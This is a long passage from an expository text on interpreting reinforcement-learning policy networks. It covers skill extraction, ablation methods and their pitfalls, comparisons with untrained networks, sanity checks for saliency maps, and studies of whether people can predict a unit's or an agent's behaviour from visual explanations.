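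A good set of skills should make it easier to stumble on a solution. The selection rule therefore takes known solutions to earlier tasks and estimates how many steps an agent choosing at random would need before it reproduced them. This estimate is the Levin loss. For a solution of T steps that takes M decisions, with n choices at each decision, it is

L = T × n^M.

With three actions, a 12-step solution has a loss of 12 × 3¹² ≈ 6.4 million. If the agent gains a skill that covers four of those steps at a time, it has four choices instead of three but needs only three decisions, so the loss falls to 12 × 4³ = 768. A skill that never helps would raise the loss to 12 × 4¹² ≈ 201 million, because it adds a wrong choice to every decision.

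The program starts with no skills, repeatedly adds the one that lowers the total loss most, and stops when no addition lowers it further. It scores each skill without using solutions from the task whose network produced it, because otherwise it could choose a skill that replays one complete solution.

In one test, agents learned to cross small grids with a single wall, then faced a larger grid with four rooms. When the goal was two rooms away, only the agents with the extracted skills learned the best route. In one episode, the skills reduced the number of decisions from 39 to 10. In the other test, each move across a grid required a particular sequence of four actions. Agents with the extracted skills learned the largest grid faster than all the alternatives, including those with skills made from whole policies. Skills that performed random sequences of actions also helped less, so the splitting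 did more than give the agent longer actions.

Alikhasi and Lelis ran each method 30 times and discarded the worst six runs, so the results probably look more reliable than they are. A method that failed completely in a fifth of its runs would appear never to fail. The new tasks were also similar to the old ones, as the method requires.

The selected skills don't always match steps that a person would name. On the smallest grid, most of them matched the four-action sequences for single moves. On a larger grid, one skill covered only half a move. Using it twice moved the agent up, but the same skill could also finish a move to the left and begin a move up. Such a skill is useful to the agent but would be hard to label in a diagram.

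### When is a part a sub-skill?

A part of the network should count as a sub-skill only if it affects the sub-tasks that depend on it and leaves others unchanged. Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, use a strict version of this test from brain research, called a double dissociation. Damaging one part must harm ability A but not B, and damaging another part must do the reverse. Both directions are needed because B might survive the first kind of damage just because it is easier.

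Modules that look separate can fail this test. Liu and colleagues trained a network to add numbers modulo 59 (keeping only the remainder after division by 59), and its diagram showed three clearly separate modules. All three worked on the same sum, so they were not three different abilities. Removing any one of them cut accuracy from 100% to between 15% and 34%, so the network needed their combined output, somewhat like a vote.

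A network can also have separate abilities without separate groups of units. Saha and colleagues trained networks on 11 simple tasks from brain research and compared two unrelated ones, responding in the opposite direction to a signal and judging which of two signals is stronger. In a network of tanh units, no choice of units separated the tasks well, and the best scored 0.08 on a measure of double dissociation. When the researchers removed combinations of activations instead of whole units, the score rose to between 0.37 and 0.47. A diagram that only groups units would miss this division. With softplus, a smooth relative of ReLU, groups of units were enough, with a score of 0.59. These networks learned from correct answers rather than rewards, but there is no obvious reason why a policy network couldn't be organised the same way.

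The taxi's co-activation groups are only candidates for sub-skills, since units may activate together only because they respond to the same thing, such as falling fuel. A much better test would be to disable each group and check which parts of the job the taxi can still do.

The evidence for the grid agents' modules is stronger. In the clearer key network, disabling either module nearly eliminated movement along its own axis and left the agent moving along the other. This is a double dissociation between movements, subject to the doubt about the output units, but not between sub-tasks, since reaching a key usually takes movement along both axes. "Get level with the key" is perhaps the broadest ability one could reasonably attribute to a module.

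The extracted sub-policies are the only parts that researchers selected for being useful in other tasks, which is what we would want from a sub-skill. But a diagram can't show them as separate regions of the network, because all 729 use the same six hidden units, with some fixed on or off. Some of them also do things the original agent never did, so their usefulness doesn't prove that the agent was already using them as skills.

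None of these agents had abilities as varied as a household robot's. In such a robot, an "open doors" module would be convincing if removing it stopped the robot from opening either the microwave or the fridge but still let it pick up an egg, and if removing a second module stopped it from picking up the egg but still let it open both doors.

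## Disabling units to test the picture

Ablation means disabling units and running the agent again. Researchers can ablate a whole module, such as the "open doors" module, a single unit, or any set of units that a diagram highlights. Unlike stimulation, which shows what a unit can make the agent do, ablation shows what the agent loses without it.

Disabling a unit tests whether the agent depends on it. Activity alone can't show this, because another unit may cancel a bright unit's contribution, or the agent might choose the same action without it. Disabling units also avoids the problem of scale, since rescaling a unit changes how bright it looks but not how much disabling it hurts performance.

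### Necessary and sufficient

A set of units is necessary for a sub-task if the agent fails without it. The set is sufficient if the agent still succeeds with all other units in that layer disabled.

If two units both detect the microwave, and either one is enough for the agent to open it, each unit is sufficient but neither is necessary. If one unit detects the microwave, the other detects that the gripper is empty, and the agent needs both facts, each unit is necessary but neither is sufficient.

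In practice, results are usually a matter of degree, such as a success rate that falls from 80% to 50%. Units are also "sufficient" only if the other layers are intact, so three sufficient units do not completely explain how the agent plays.

### What to put in a unit's place

Researchers disable a unit by replacing its activation with another number, because no activation value represents an absent unit. They usually use zero, the unit's mean activation, or its activation in another randomly chosen state, which is known as resampling.

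The value that replaces a disabled unit's output can itself harm the agent's performance. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, call this effect spoofing, because the replacement value adds false information. They distinguish it from deletion, where the network loses the information that the unit carried, and only deletion measures the unit's importance.

For example, a unit might output 2 when the gripper is empty and 6 when it is holding something. Setting the unit to zero gives later layers a value they have never received from it, and so does setting it to its mean, which is 4 if both situations are equally common. Resampling gives 2 or 6, values that later layers have received before, but half the time the value is wrong for the current situation, so this unit may signal a full gripper while all the others signal an empty one.

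Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, put such replacements on a single scale:

λ = 2(m − v) / Δ

Here v is the replacement value, m is the midpoint between the unit's values in two contrasting situations, and Δ is its value in the other situation minus its value in the current one. A λ of 1 means the normal signal, 0 means no signal, and −1 means the opposite signal. If the gripper is empty, m is 4 and Δ is 6 − 2 = 4. Replacing the activation with 4 then gives a λ of 0, and replacing it with 6 gives −1. Replacing it with zero gives 2, which is twice the normal "empty" signal. If the gripper is full, replacing it with zero gives −2. Setting this unit to zero therefore doesn't remove its signal.

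These side effects can be larger than the effect researchers want to measure. Li and Janson propose replacing a component's output with whichever constant does the least damage. A constant carries no information about the input, so they attribute any extra damage from the usual methods to spoofing. They tested this on a language model that had to complete a sentence with the right name. For the median component, the best constant did only 11% as much damage as zeroing, 18% as much as resampling and 33% as much as using the mean.

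Setting disabled units to their mean is not always the safest choice. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018) found in *On the importance of single directions for generalization* that this did more damage to image classifiers than setting the units to zero. One possible reason is that many ReLU units often output zero in normal use.

Tests of sufficiency are even more sensitive to the replacement value, because they replace almost everything. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) tested a set of language-model components by replacing everything else. The model's prediction survived in 33% of cases when the replacement was zero, but in only 3% with resampling. Zeroing also removes the components that work against the prediction, so the small set looks better than it is.

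### Three active units in Pong

Norton (2026), in *Emergent Sparsity in Frozen Random CNN Feature Extractors for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, ablated units in agents that play Atari games. The agents process images with three convolutional layers whose random weights stay fixed. These layers turn each stack of four game frames into 3,136 numbers, which pass through two trained layers of 64 ReLU units each, then to trained outputs for the action and the value estimate (the return the agent expects). Norton counts a unit as active if its mean activation over 1,000 frames is above 0.01.

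One of these agents learned to play Pong very well with only 3 active units in the first trained layer:

| Unit | Fisher ratio | Correlation with value estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 42 | 0.724 | 0.513 |
| 47 | 0.801 | 0.277 |
| 54 | 0.014 | 0.516 |

The Fisher ratio compares how much a unit's average activation differs between actions with how much its activation varies within each action. Unit 54 barely distinguishes "up", "down" and "stay", so anyone choosing units by their relationship to the actions would leave it out. Yet disabling it cut the agent's score from +19.4 to +7.4, on a scale from −21 to +21.

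Norton's explanation is that unit 54 mainly carries the value estimate. The correlations only weakly support this, because unit 42's is almost the same as unit 54's. Norton also finds that the three units together predict the value estimate almost perfectly, with an R² of 0.993 (1 would be perfect). This is to be expected, because the network computes the estimate from this layer and the layer's other 61 units output almost nothing.

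A bigger problem is that disabling unit 54 lowers the score by 12 points, which means that the unit affects the agent's actions as well as its value estimate. During evaluation, the agent takes the action its policy rates highest and does not use the value estimate, so disabling a unit that served only that estimate would not change the score. Unit 54 can affect both because the parts of the network that handle actions and value separate only after the second layer, and every unit in that layer receives unit 54's output.

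Unit 54 might affect the actions so much, despite a Fisher ratio near zero, because it matters only in combination with another unit. Suppose the right move is "up" when exactly one of two units is on, and "down" otherwise. Each unit could be on half the time for both moves, but the agent would still need both units to choose correctly. Unit 54 might instead have a large, steady output that works like a bias. The second layer would have adapted to that output during training, and setting it to zero would shift every sum in the layer.

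Setting unit 54 to its mean instead of zero would help decide between these explanations. If the score returns to about +19, the agent probably needs only the unit's steady output. If it stays near +7, the agent probably uses information carried by changes in the unit's activation.

### When nearly every unit is active

When Norton trained the image stage as well, as is usual, 58 to 64 of the 64 units were active in Pong. A diagram marking active units would colour nearly every circle in the layer and show almost nothing about where any ability is located.

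Norton also disabled all the active units at once. Every Pong agent then scored −21, whether it had 1 active unit or 64, and Norton takes this as confirmation that the active units are necessary. But the definition of "active" almost guarantees this result. The remaining units output close to zero on every frame, so the next layer's output depends almost entirely on its own biases. The agent no longer receives information about the game and repeats the same action whatever happens.

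| Pong agent | Active units | Intact | Only active units kept | Active units disabled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random image stage | 3 | +15.2 | +14.8 | −21.0 |
| Trained image stage | 64 | +19.7 | +19.6 | −21.0 |

Keeping only the active units is more informative when there are few of them. The first agent in the table (a different one from the agent with unit 54) could have depended on a unit that is almost always inactive but becomes active at a critical moment. Its score of +14.8 in this test makes that unlikely. For the second agent, the same test disables nothing. Disabling units one at a time is even more informative, because it can show whether each unit matters.

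Norton also reports that the active units were already necessary after 5 million training steps, long before the agents played well. At that point, two of the three agents in this experiment scored −21.0 with every unit working, so disabling units couldn't have lowered their scores.

Active units may do nothing useful. In Freeway, a game in which a chicken crosses ten lanes of traffic, an agent that always presses "up" gets about 65% of the best possible score without using the screen. Disabling the 4 active units in one Freeway agent lowered its score only from 22.0 to 21.9.

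A large drop in score can also mislead. Another Freeway agent scored 20.8, and disabling its 5 active units in the first trained layer reduced this to zero. Norton counts these units as functional. But disabling only the active units in the second layer raised the score to 22.4, about what an agent gets by always pressing "up". The agent may have been ignoring the traffic. In that case, disabling the first layer's units lowered the score only because the remaining biases led it to choose some other action.

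The number of active units also depends on details that have little to do with skill. In a follow-up, *Why Units Die in the Layer After a Frozen Random Encoder*, Norton (2026) again trained Pong agents with a random image stage, but subtracted the game's average screen from every input. The number of live units (those that switch on for at least 1% of screens) rose from between 3 and 6 to between 59 and 63, even though the game and the random image stages were the same. Norton therefore withdraws an earlier conclusion that the number of active units reflects how complex a game is.

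The follow-up also tested whether agents depend on their live units by disabling those units first and then the others. This check failed in three experiments, and Norton did not run it on the new Pong agents.

### Disabling groups of units in a control task

Meyes, Schneider and Meisen (2020), in *How Do You Act?*, disabled units in agents whose networks were trained throughout. The agents learned three tasks: swinging up a pendulum, balancing a pole on a moving cart, and swinging up a pole on a cart and then balancing it. Each actor had hidden layers of 400 and 300 ReLU units. In each test, the researchers set a block of neighbouring units to zero, covering between 5% and 90% of one layer, and they moved the block along the layer between tests.

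The balancing agent could generally lose up to half of its first layer without affecting its performance, but losing even a small part of its second layer made it perform much worse. The pendulum agent was sensitive to losses in the first layer but could lose a third of its second layer with little effect. Meyes and colleagues suggest that the first layer represents how to swing up and the second how to control the cart.

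This fits the results, but the researchers tested only one agent per task, and a different one for each. The sensitive layer might differ between two agents trained on the same task. Disabling parts of a single network that can perform both tasks would better test where each ability is located.

Some ablations improved an agent's score. Meyes and colleagues suggest that units can have competing roles, so removing some of them resolves a conflict. Where ablation had no effect, they suggest that the network had more units than it needed or that other units carried the same information.

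In the swing-up task with the cart, disabling a block of 20 consecutive first-layer units usually made little difference, but disabling units 100 to 119 or 270 to 289 made the agent fail. The order of units in a layer is arbitrary, so these blocks are much like random groups. If a diagram had highlighted one of the two blocks that caused failure, the result would have looked like strong support for the diagram. Readers would need the results for the other blocks to judge how often disabling a random group of 20 units makes the agent fail.

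### Selective units need not be important

A unit that is active in one sub-task and quiet in the others looks like a good candidate for a sub-skill. Morcos and colleagues tested a similar idea in image classifiers. They measured each unit's selectivity as

selectivity = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest),

where μ_max is the unit's mean activation for the class that activates it most, and μ_rest is its mean for all other classes. A unit that averages 3 for cats and 1 for everything else has a selectivity of 0.5.

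They then disabled each unit and measured how much worse the network performed. In a network that reads handwritten digits, the correlation between selectivity and damage was only 0.095. In one that classifies small photographs it was −0.428, so the more selective units tended to matter less. Many highly selective units had hardly any effect when disabled.

Later results are mixed. *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020) describes one study in which disabling units selective for the orientation of edges hurt accuracy more than disabling less selective ones. In another, disabling single units confirmed the finding from Morcos and colleagues, but disabling many units together suggested that selectivity is useful. One explanation for the conflict is redundancy. If several units detect cats, disabling one of them does little damage.

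These experiments measured selectivity for classes of images rather than sub-tasks, and the networks learned from correct answers rather than rewards. Even so, they give good reason not to assume a unit is important just because it is active only when the agent uses the microwave.

### Backups and counterweights

Redundancy can also hide a unit from an activity diagram altogether. Suppose that units P and Q in one layer both output 1 when the agent sees a microwave and 0 otherwise. The next layer contains R = ReLU(P) and B = ReLU(Q − P), and the agent's score for "open" is R + B. When the agent sees a microwave, disabling units has these effects:

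| Disabled | R | B | Score for "open" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| P | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| P and B | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the intact network, the inputs from P and Q to B always cancel, so B is inactive in every state and a diagram of active units would leave it blank. Disabling B alone has no effect, and B becomes essential only after P is disabled.

*Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives a real example from a language model that has to complete "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Three of the model's attention heads, parts that move information between words, help supply the name. The model's preference for the right name over the wrong one is normally 2.57, and disabling these three heads changes it by only 0.28, because eight backup heads compensate. Disabling all eleven does 1.9 times as much damage as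 the heads' separate effects would suggest.

To find backup heads, Gong and colleagues disabled each head twice, once with the three main heads working and once without them, and ranked the heads by how much their effect grew when the main heads were missing. This ranking placed a known backup above another head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that examined only the intact model. When they instead removed other groups of three heads, causing similar damage, the ranking no longer found the backups.

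Disabling a unit can cause only a small drop even when no backup has taken over. Ahmad and colleagues argue that many apparent backups are counterweights, which oppose the main component even in the intact model. Suppose the main unit adds 3 to an action's score and a counterweight driven by it subtracts 1, for a total of 2. Disabling the main unit removes both contributions, so the score falls by 2 instead of 3, even though no unit has changed its function. In four language models, 52 of the 81 components they tested were counterweights, and their contributions changed roughly in proportion to the strength of the main signal.

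In these language models, later parts can use the output of every earlier part. A small policy network in which each layer takes input only from the one before has fewer ways to compensate for a disabled unit. But it can still contain duplicates, like the network that learned addition twice. The CoinRun agent could still detect some buzzsaws without its main buzzsaw feature.

### Checking a highlighted diagram

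Suppose that a diagram highlights eight units shared by the two microwave sub-tasks, opening the microwave and taking out an apple. A reasonable test would have three steps:

1. **Predict the change in behaviour.** Before the test, write down which sub-tasks should suffer and by how much. For example, success at both microwave sub-tasks should fall by at least 30 percentage points, and success at putting an apple in the sink by no more than 5.
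2. **Disable the highlighted units.** Run the agent on all three sub-tasks, in episodes that played no part in making the diagram. Then repeat the test with a different replacement value, as *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) does by using both zero and the mean.
3. **Compare with random sets.** Draw many sets of eight other units, with the same number from each layer and similar mean activations during the microwave sub-tasks, and disable each set in the same way.

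Matching for activity is important because, in a network with many silent units, disabling a random set would usually do little harm, so almost any active set would look special by comparison. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) goes further in a vision model by comparing the ablation with random disturbances of the same size as the one it causes.

The number of random sets matters too. *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (2026) compares a chosen set of 2,672 units with five random sets that match it layer by layer. If a chosen set were no different from five random ones, disabling it would still do the most damage one time in six. With 19 random sets, the chance falls to one in 20.

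A diagram can't be tested this way if it highlights every active unit in a layer, as with Norton's three, because that leaves no similar units for comparison. The best option is then to disable the highlighted units one at a time.

If disabling the eight units harms performance on the microwave sub-tasks more than disabling any random set does, and leaves the sink sub-task unaffected, the prediction from the diagram was correct. If performance drops on all three sub-tasks, the units probably do something more general, such as recognising objects. If nothing changes, the units may be irrelevant, or other units may be able to take over their role, so a useful next test is to disable them together with other units that respond to the microwave.

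## What people can and cannot tell by looking

Most people who see a diagram of a policy network draw conclusions from its clusters, colours and overlaps without ever disabling a unit to check them. Some of those patterns come from training, but others come from how someone laid out the diagram, which episodes they recorded, or how the network was wired before training.

### The position of a unit

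In an ordinary fully connected network, the order of units within a layer is arbitrary. Unit J, for example, receives contributions of 0.4, −0.6 and 0.6, which have the same sum in any order. Swapping two circles in a layer, along with their lines, therefore gives an equally correct drawing of the same network. A layer of 64 units can be drawn in about 10⁸⁹ orders.

Suppose that three of the eight units in a layer are active while the agent opens the microwave, and that active units are drawn as red circles. There are 56 ways to place three red circles among eight, and in six of them all three are side by side. A random order therefore produces a "microwave region" 11% of the time, while sorting the units by activation always produces one. Partial clusters are more common. If 8 of 64 units are active, a random order places at least two of them next to each other 63% of the time.

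A unit's position can carry information if a program places strongly connected units close together, as Soligo and colleagues did with their modular agents, but readers need to know that rule. Because a page has only two dimensions, such a program will also put some weakly connected units next to each other.

It is safer to compare two drawings of the same network with the units in the same order, because each position then represents the same unit in both. This doesn't work for two separately trained networks, because the twelfth unit in one has no special relationship to the twelfth unit in the other, even if both agents behave identically.

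An easy way to check whether a cluster comes from the layout is to redraw the diagram in several random orders and see if the cluster disappears. Any pattern that remains, such as a few units having most of the thick lines, belongs to the network.

### Choosing what to show

Researchers also have to choose which episodes to draw. If a unit is active in 30% of episodes for reasons unrelated to the microwave, a researcher who looks through ten microwave episodes has a 97% chance of finding at least one in which it is active. A drawing of such an episode would make the unit look connected to the microwave.

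Researchers often check a unit's label by showing people the inputs that activate it most. *Beyond Top Activations* (2025) points out that this leaves out the unit's weaker responses and doesn't test whether everything that fits the label activates the unit. For example, a unit's ten strongest responses might all be to microwaves, even though it also responds weakly to fridges and doesn't respond to most other microwaves. According to *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025), a good explanation should tell people which inputs activate a unit strongly and which don't.

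The colour scale also affects what people see. Suppose the highest activation in a layer is 2.0 when the agent opens the microwave and 0.1 when it puts an apple in the sink. If the program scales each drawing's colours to that drawing's own maximum, the most active unit appears in full red in both. If it uses one scale for both drawings, the most active unit in the sink drawing is almost white. The two versions give very different impressions of how much of the layer the sink task uses, but neither is wrong, because a unit's scale is partly an arbitrary result of how the network stores its numbers.

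### What an untrained network looks like

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and found "active" brain regions using a standard analysis of the time. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that research on neural networks has the same problem, because many popular methods produce plausible explanations even for networks with random weights. It recommends also running each method on a randomised copy of the network.

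Comparing the trained network with an untrained one is useful because a pattern of activity can come from the inputs, the wiring or the training. If both networks have the same wiring and inputs, any pattern they share can be explained without training.

Overlap between sub-tasks is a good example. Take a layer of ReLU units with random weights and no biases, and treat each observation as a list of numbers, which is a direction in space. If the angle between two observations is θ degrees, the share of units active for both is about (180 − θ)/360. Half the units are active for each observation alone, so the intersection over union is

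IoU = (180 − θ) / (180 + θ).

The two microwave sub-tasks involve nearly the same view, so even an agent that has learned nothing would share far more active units between them than between unrelated sub-tasks. If the angle between the two views is 20°, the IoU of that agent's active units is 0.80, compared with 0.33 for unrelated views at 90°. No one can credit the shared units boxed in Ao and colleagues' diagram to a learned ability without first comparing them with this baseline.

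McInroe and colleagues included an untrained network in their study of the robot arm. They trained two kinds of agent, one that received camera images and one that received a short list of numbers representing each image. A separate network, which had learned to compress and rebuild pictures of the scene, produced these numbers. To plot the activations from each step, they reduced them to three dimensions with principal component analysis, which keeps as much of the variation as possible, and coloured each point by its reward.

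In the plots for both trained agents, situations with similar rewards were close together. But a network with random weights showed a similar level of structure when it received the compressed images, for all four ways of choosing the weights. The structure alone therefore doesn't show that training taught a network which situations were promising. An untrained network that received the full images didn't show the structure.

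The plot is evidence of learning for the agent that saw images, but not for the one that saw compressed images. The compressed images were already organised in a way that matched the reward, probably because the reward rises as the gripper approaches the object. Two moments with the gripper in nearly the same place have similar rewards and similar inputs, and even random layers tend to keep similar inputs close together. McInroe and colleagues judged the plots by eye, so we can't tell from the comparison how much structure training added to the compressed-image agent.

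Other researchers have since found equally close matches between trained and untrained networks using numerical measures. *Interpreting GFlowNets for Drug Discovery* (2025) examined a policy that builds molecules step by step. It used probes, which are simple models trained to predict a property from a network's activations. On drug-likeness, the probes scored 0.586 with the trained network and 0.581 with an untrained one. The two scores differed by no more than 0.036 on any property, and the untrained network scored slightly higher for molecular size and weight. The description of the atoms already contained the information the probes used.

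Written labels can fail the same test. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on trained and randomised language models with between 70 million and 6.9 billion weights. Another language model described each feature, and they scored how well the description predicted when the feature was active. In many settings, the scores were similar for trained and randomised models, even though the features were different. Features in randomised models mostly responded to one or a few particular words, while the later layers of trained models had features that were less tied to single words.

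Comparing trained networks with random ones can also support a method. In *The Signs Were Always There* (2026), a search for readable features in three language models had average scores of 0.76 to 0.84 with trained weights and 0.60 to 0.68 with random ones, where 0.5 is chance. A pattern that exists without training may also take on a different significance after training. *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* (2026) found that untrained vision networks shared structure with each other far above chance. The amount they shared had almost no correlation (0.06) with how well they predicted activity in a visual area of the brain, but in trained networks the correlation was 0.74.

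For a fair comparison using a policy diagram, the trained and untrained networks should receive the same recorded observations, because an untrained agent acting on its own would end up in different situations. The size of the random weights also matters, since Heap and colleagues found that randomised models resembled trained ones more closely when their weights had the same average and spread as the trained weights. If the diagram's lines represent weight updates, an untrained network has no updates to show, so the right comparison is a network trained with shuffled rewards.

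Comparison with an untrained network is a minimum test, as *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* acknowledges. A diagram that looks quite different after training reflects something that training changed, but several incompatible explanations of what changed may fit the diagram equally well.

### Saliency maps put to the test

Saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that mattered to a network's output, received similar scrutiny earlier. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) used image classifiers to test several methods of making these maps. In one test, they replaced the trained weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output down, and checked whether the map changed. In the other, they trained a network on shuffled labels, which it could only memorise, and compared its maps with those of a network trained on the correct labels.

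Two methods, guided backpropagation and guided Grad-CAM, produced almost the same map however many layers were random. Their maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple program that traces outlines without training. People had found such maps convincing because they outlined the object. Two other methods, the plain gradient and Grad-CAM, passed the test because their maps changed when layers were randomized.

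For some methods, the result depended on whether the colours showed the sign of each value or only its size. One such method multiplies each pixel's value by the slope of the output with respect to that pixel. When Adebayo and colleagues displayed only the sizes, the outline of a bird was still visible after they had randomised several blocks of layers, but when they kept the signs, the rank correlation with the original map fell to zero almost immediately. The outline survives because it comes partly from the image. A black pixel with a value of zero scores zero whatever the weights are. Similarly, if lines show activation times weight, every line from an inactive unit disappears even if the weights are random.

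*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) later found that the results of the random-weight test depend on the images and the task. Guided backpropagation passed too on images designed to contain several objects, only one of which determined the label. Researchers nevertheless now apply the test to their own methods, as in *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025), where the maps changed considerably once the weights were random.

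A saliency map can depend on the trained weights and still mislead people about what an agent has learned. Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, collected 46 claims about reinforcement-learning agents that researchers had based on such maps. Forty were explanations of the agent's behaviour, and only three came with any further experiment. One claim was that an agent had noticed a diver in a game but "misunderstood" it as an enemy, which would be hard to disprove with any observation.

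Atrey and colleagues then tested three hypotheses of their own by changing the games. In Breakout, the player bounces a ball at a wall of bricks, and a popular explanation is that agents learn to aim at a tunnel through the wall. The tunnel was bright on the saliency map, as predicted. But when the researchers moved the bricks sideways, the brightness depended heavily on where the tunnel was, rather than simply moving with it. The agent may have learned something about one part of the screen, or it may have seen tunnels in only a few places and failed to recognise them elsewhere.

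In Amidar, a game similar to Pac-Man, the displayed score was often as bright on the saliency map as the player's character. Atrey and colleagues changed the displayed score in four ways. All four made the agent play worse, some much more than others, but the score's brightness on the map stayed nearly the same. The map correctly showed that the score mattered, but not how it affected the agent's play.

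The third hypothesis was that enemies become brighter as they approach the player, which the researchers thought they had seen while watching. In 1,000 recorded frames, only one of the five enemies showed a modest correlation of this kind (−0.275). When the researchers moved that enemy closer or further away themselves, the correlation almost disappeared (−0.028).

### Manipulated pictures

Another popular way to picture a network is feature visualisation, in which a program adjusts a synthetic image until it activates a chosen unit as strongly as possible. In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) showed that someone with access to a network can make these images show almost anything. They gave an image classifier a small added circuit that detects whether the input is a real photograph or a synthetic image. A "feather" unit still responds to feathers in photographs,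 but when the input is synthetic, the circuit passes on the signal from a different unit, so the visualisation shows something else, such as a donut or the Mona Lisa. The classifier's accuracy barely changed, from 69.1% to 68.7%.

In a second network, the researchers added units that stay silent on ordinary photographs and become active only at the extreme activations that feature visualisation produces. This made the visualisations of all 512 units in one layer nearly identical without changing the network's accuracy. A diagram of active units would instead miss the added units, leaving them blank however many episodes of ordinary inputs it covered.

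Deliberate tampering is rare, so Geirhos and colleagues also checked an ordinary network. If a synthetic "cat" image explains how the network recognises cats, it should activate roughly the same units as photographs of cats. In the first two thirds of the layers, its activations resembled those for cat photographs no more than the activations for photographs of aeroplanes or flowers did. The similarity increased only in later layers.

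They also proved that, without strong assumptions about a unit, nobody can use a feature visualisation to predict reliably even whether the unit's output on a new input will be closer to its maximum or its minimum. The visualisation shows where the output is highest, but two units can reach the same maximum on the same input and behave quite differently everywhere else.

### Can people predict a unit's response?

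Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, tested how well example images help people predict what activates a unit in a network. Participants saw images that activated a unit strongly or weakly, then chose which of two new photographs would activate it more. They were right 82% of the time when the examples were synthetic images and 92% of the time when they were ordinary photographs. They were also faster and more confident with the photographs. Guessing would give 50%, and people who saw no examples did little better.

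The two experiments were small, with 10 and 23 participants, but the second replicated the first. Experts did no better than lay people. Participants scored slightly higher on units that researchers had picked as easy to interpret than on random units, but the difference could easily be due to chance. When participants saw a single example instead of a full set, accuracy fell to 65% for synthetic images and 73% for photographs, which matters because publications often print only one example.

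These scores are close to the best case, because Borowski and colleagues chose test photographs from the extremes of each unit's range. In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) repeated the task with more than 1,900 people, 767 units and nine networks. With extreme test photographs, people shown ordinary photographs as examples were right about 80% of the time. For two of the networks, the researchers then used slightly less extreme test photographs, from around the 99th percentile of each unit's activations. Accuracy dropped sharply, and with synthetic examples it fell close to chance.

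People who had learned to recognise what activates a unit most could tell little about how it behaves the rest of the time. An agent spends most of its time in ordinary situations, so a label based on the few times a unit is most active may not help much in understanding what the unit usually does. Newer and larger networks were no easier to interpret than one from almost a decade earlier.

Understanding why a unit responds is harder still. In *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, Zimmermann (2021) asked people to predict how covering part of a photograph would change a unit's activation. They were right 68% of the time with feature visualisations and 60% without any. Simpler pictures helped at least as much. Of these tasks, this one is closest to reading a policy diagram, because explaining a sub-skill also means saying what would happen if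 something were different.

### Can people predict what an agent will do?

In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (Anderson, Dodge and colleagues, 2019), 124 people without training in AI watched an agent play a simple strategy game. At each of 14 decision points, they predicted which object it would attack and then saw what it did. One group saw only the game, a second also saw saliency maps, a third also saw bars showing the future rewards the agent expected from each action, and a fourth also saw the maps and the bars.

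At the end, participants described how the agent made its decisions, and the researchers scored their answers. Only the group that saw both kinds of picture scored significantly higher than the group that saw neither. Participants' success at predicting the agent's moves varied a lot from one decision to another, and no group showed signs of improving over time, so people could describe the agent better without becoming reliably better at predicting its moves.

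The bars did help some people find a fault. The agent predicted heavy penalties for hitting its allies even when it was attacking enemies. All eight participants who noticed this had seen the bars. About half of all participants saw the bars, so if the bars made no difference, there would be only a 0.4% chance that all eight had seen them. The evidence for the saliency maps is weaker. Of the 15 people who noticed that the agent behaved differently when it was about to die, 10 had seen the maps, and at least that many would have seen them by chance about 15% of the time.

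In *Transparency and Explanation in Deep Reinforcement Learning Neural Networks* (2018), Iyer, Li and colleagues tested maps that highlight whole objects in Ms. Pac-Man. Forty people watched short clips and judged whether a set of maps belonged to each clip. They were right 61% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The maps were no more helpful than plain screenshots for predicting the next move, but they did change what people noticed. In one clip, 75% of those with screenshots expected Pac-Man to go left for a cherry, whereas 60% of those with maps expected it to keep going down towards some pellets.

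Explanations in words have had better results. In *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (2025), people predicted an agent's next action, read an explanation written by a language model, and predicted again. The odds of a correct answer were 4 to 18 times as high as with no explanation or with two simpler kinds of text. They were about the same as with explanations by human experts. However, participants could see the explanation while they answered. *RACCER* (2023) used a harder test. People studied ten situations with explanations of when the agent would have acted differently, then predicted its actions in ten situations without help. They did better than people who studied with an earlier explanation method.

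This kind of explanation doesn't always help. *ACTER* (2024) showed people crashes by a simulated driving agent and asked which action would have prevented each one. People whose explanations named an alternative action were right in 42.59% of cases, compared with 42.22% for people whose explanations showed only when the agent should have acted differently. The task required reasoning about a chain of events, as most household sub-tasks do.

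How much people like an explanation is a poor substitute for these measurements. *Understanding Your Agent* (2023) asked participants which of two written explanations was more helpful. Invented details in some of the explanations made no significant difference to participants' preferences.

### What people infer without seeing the network

A diagram should also tell people more than they could learn by watching the agent. Hilpert and colleagues studied what people can learn from watching alone. After their nine interviews, they showed 34 people videos of two learning agents, presented as a robot cleaning a room and a robot arm pushing a box of medicine across a table. Each person saw six videos, covering early, middle and late training for each robot, and answered four open questions about each video. This gave 816 responses on the robots' goals, knowledge, decisions and ways of learning.

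People could follow the robots' progress without seeing the network. They rated the cleaning robot as learning faster at first and the arm as catching up later, which matched the actual learning curves. A diagram that mainly shows that the agent has improved therefore adds little.

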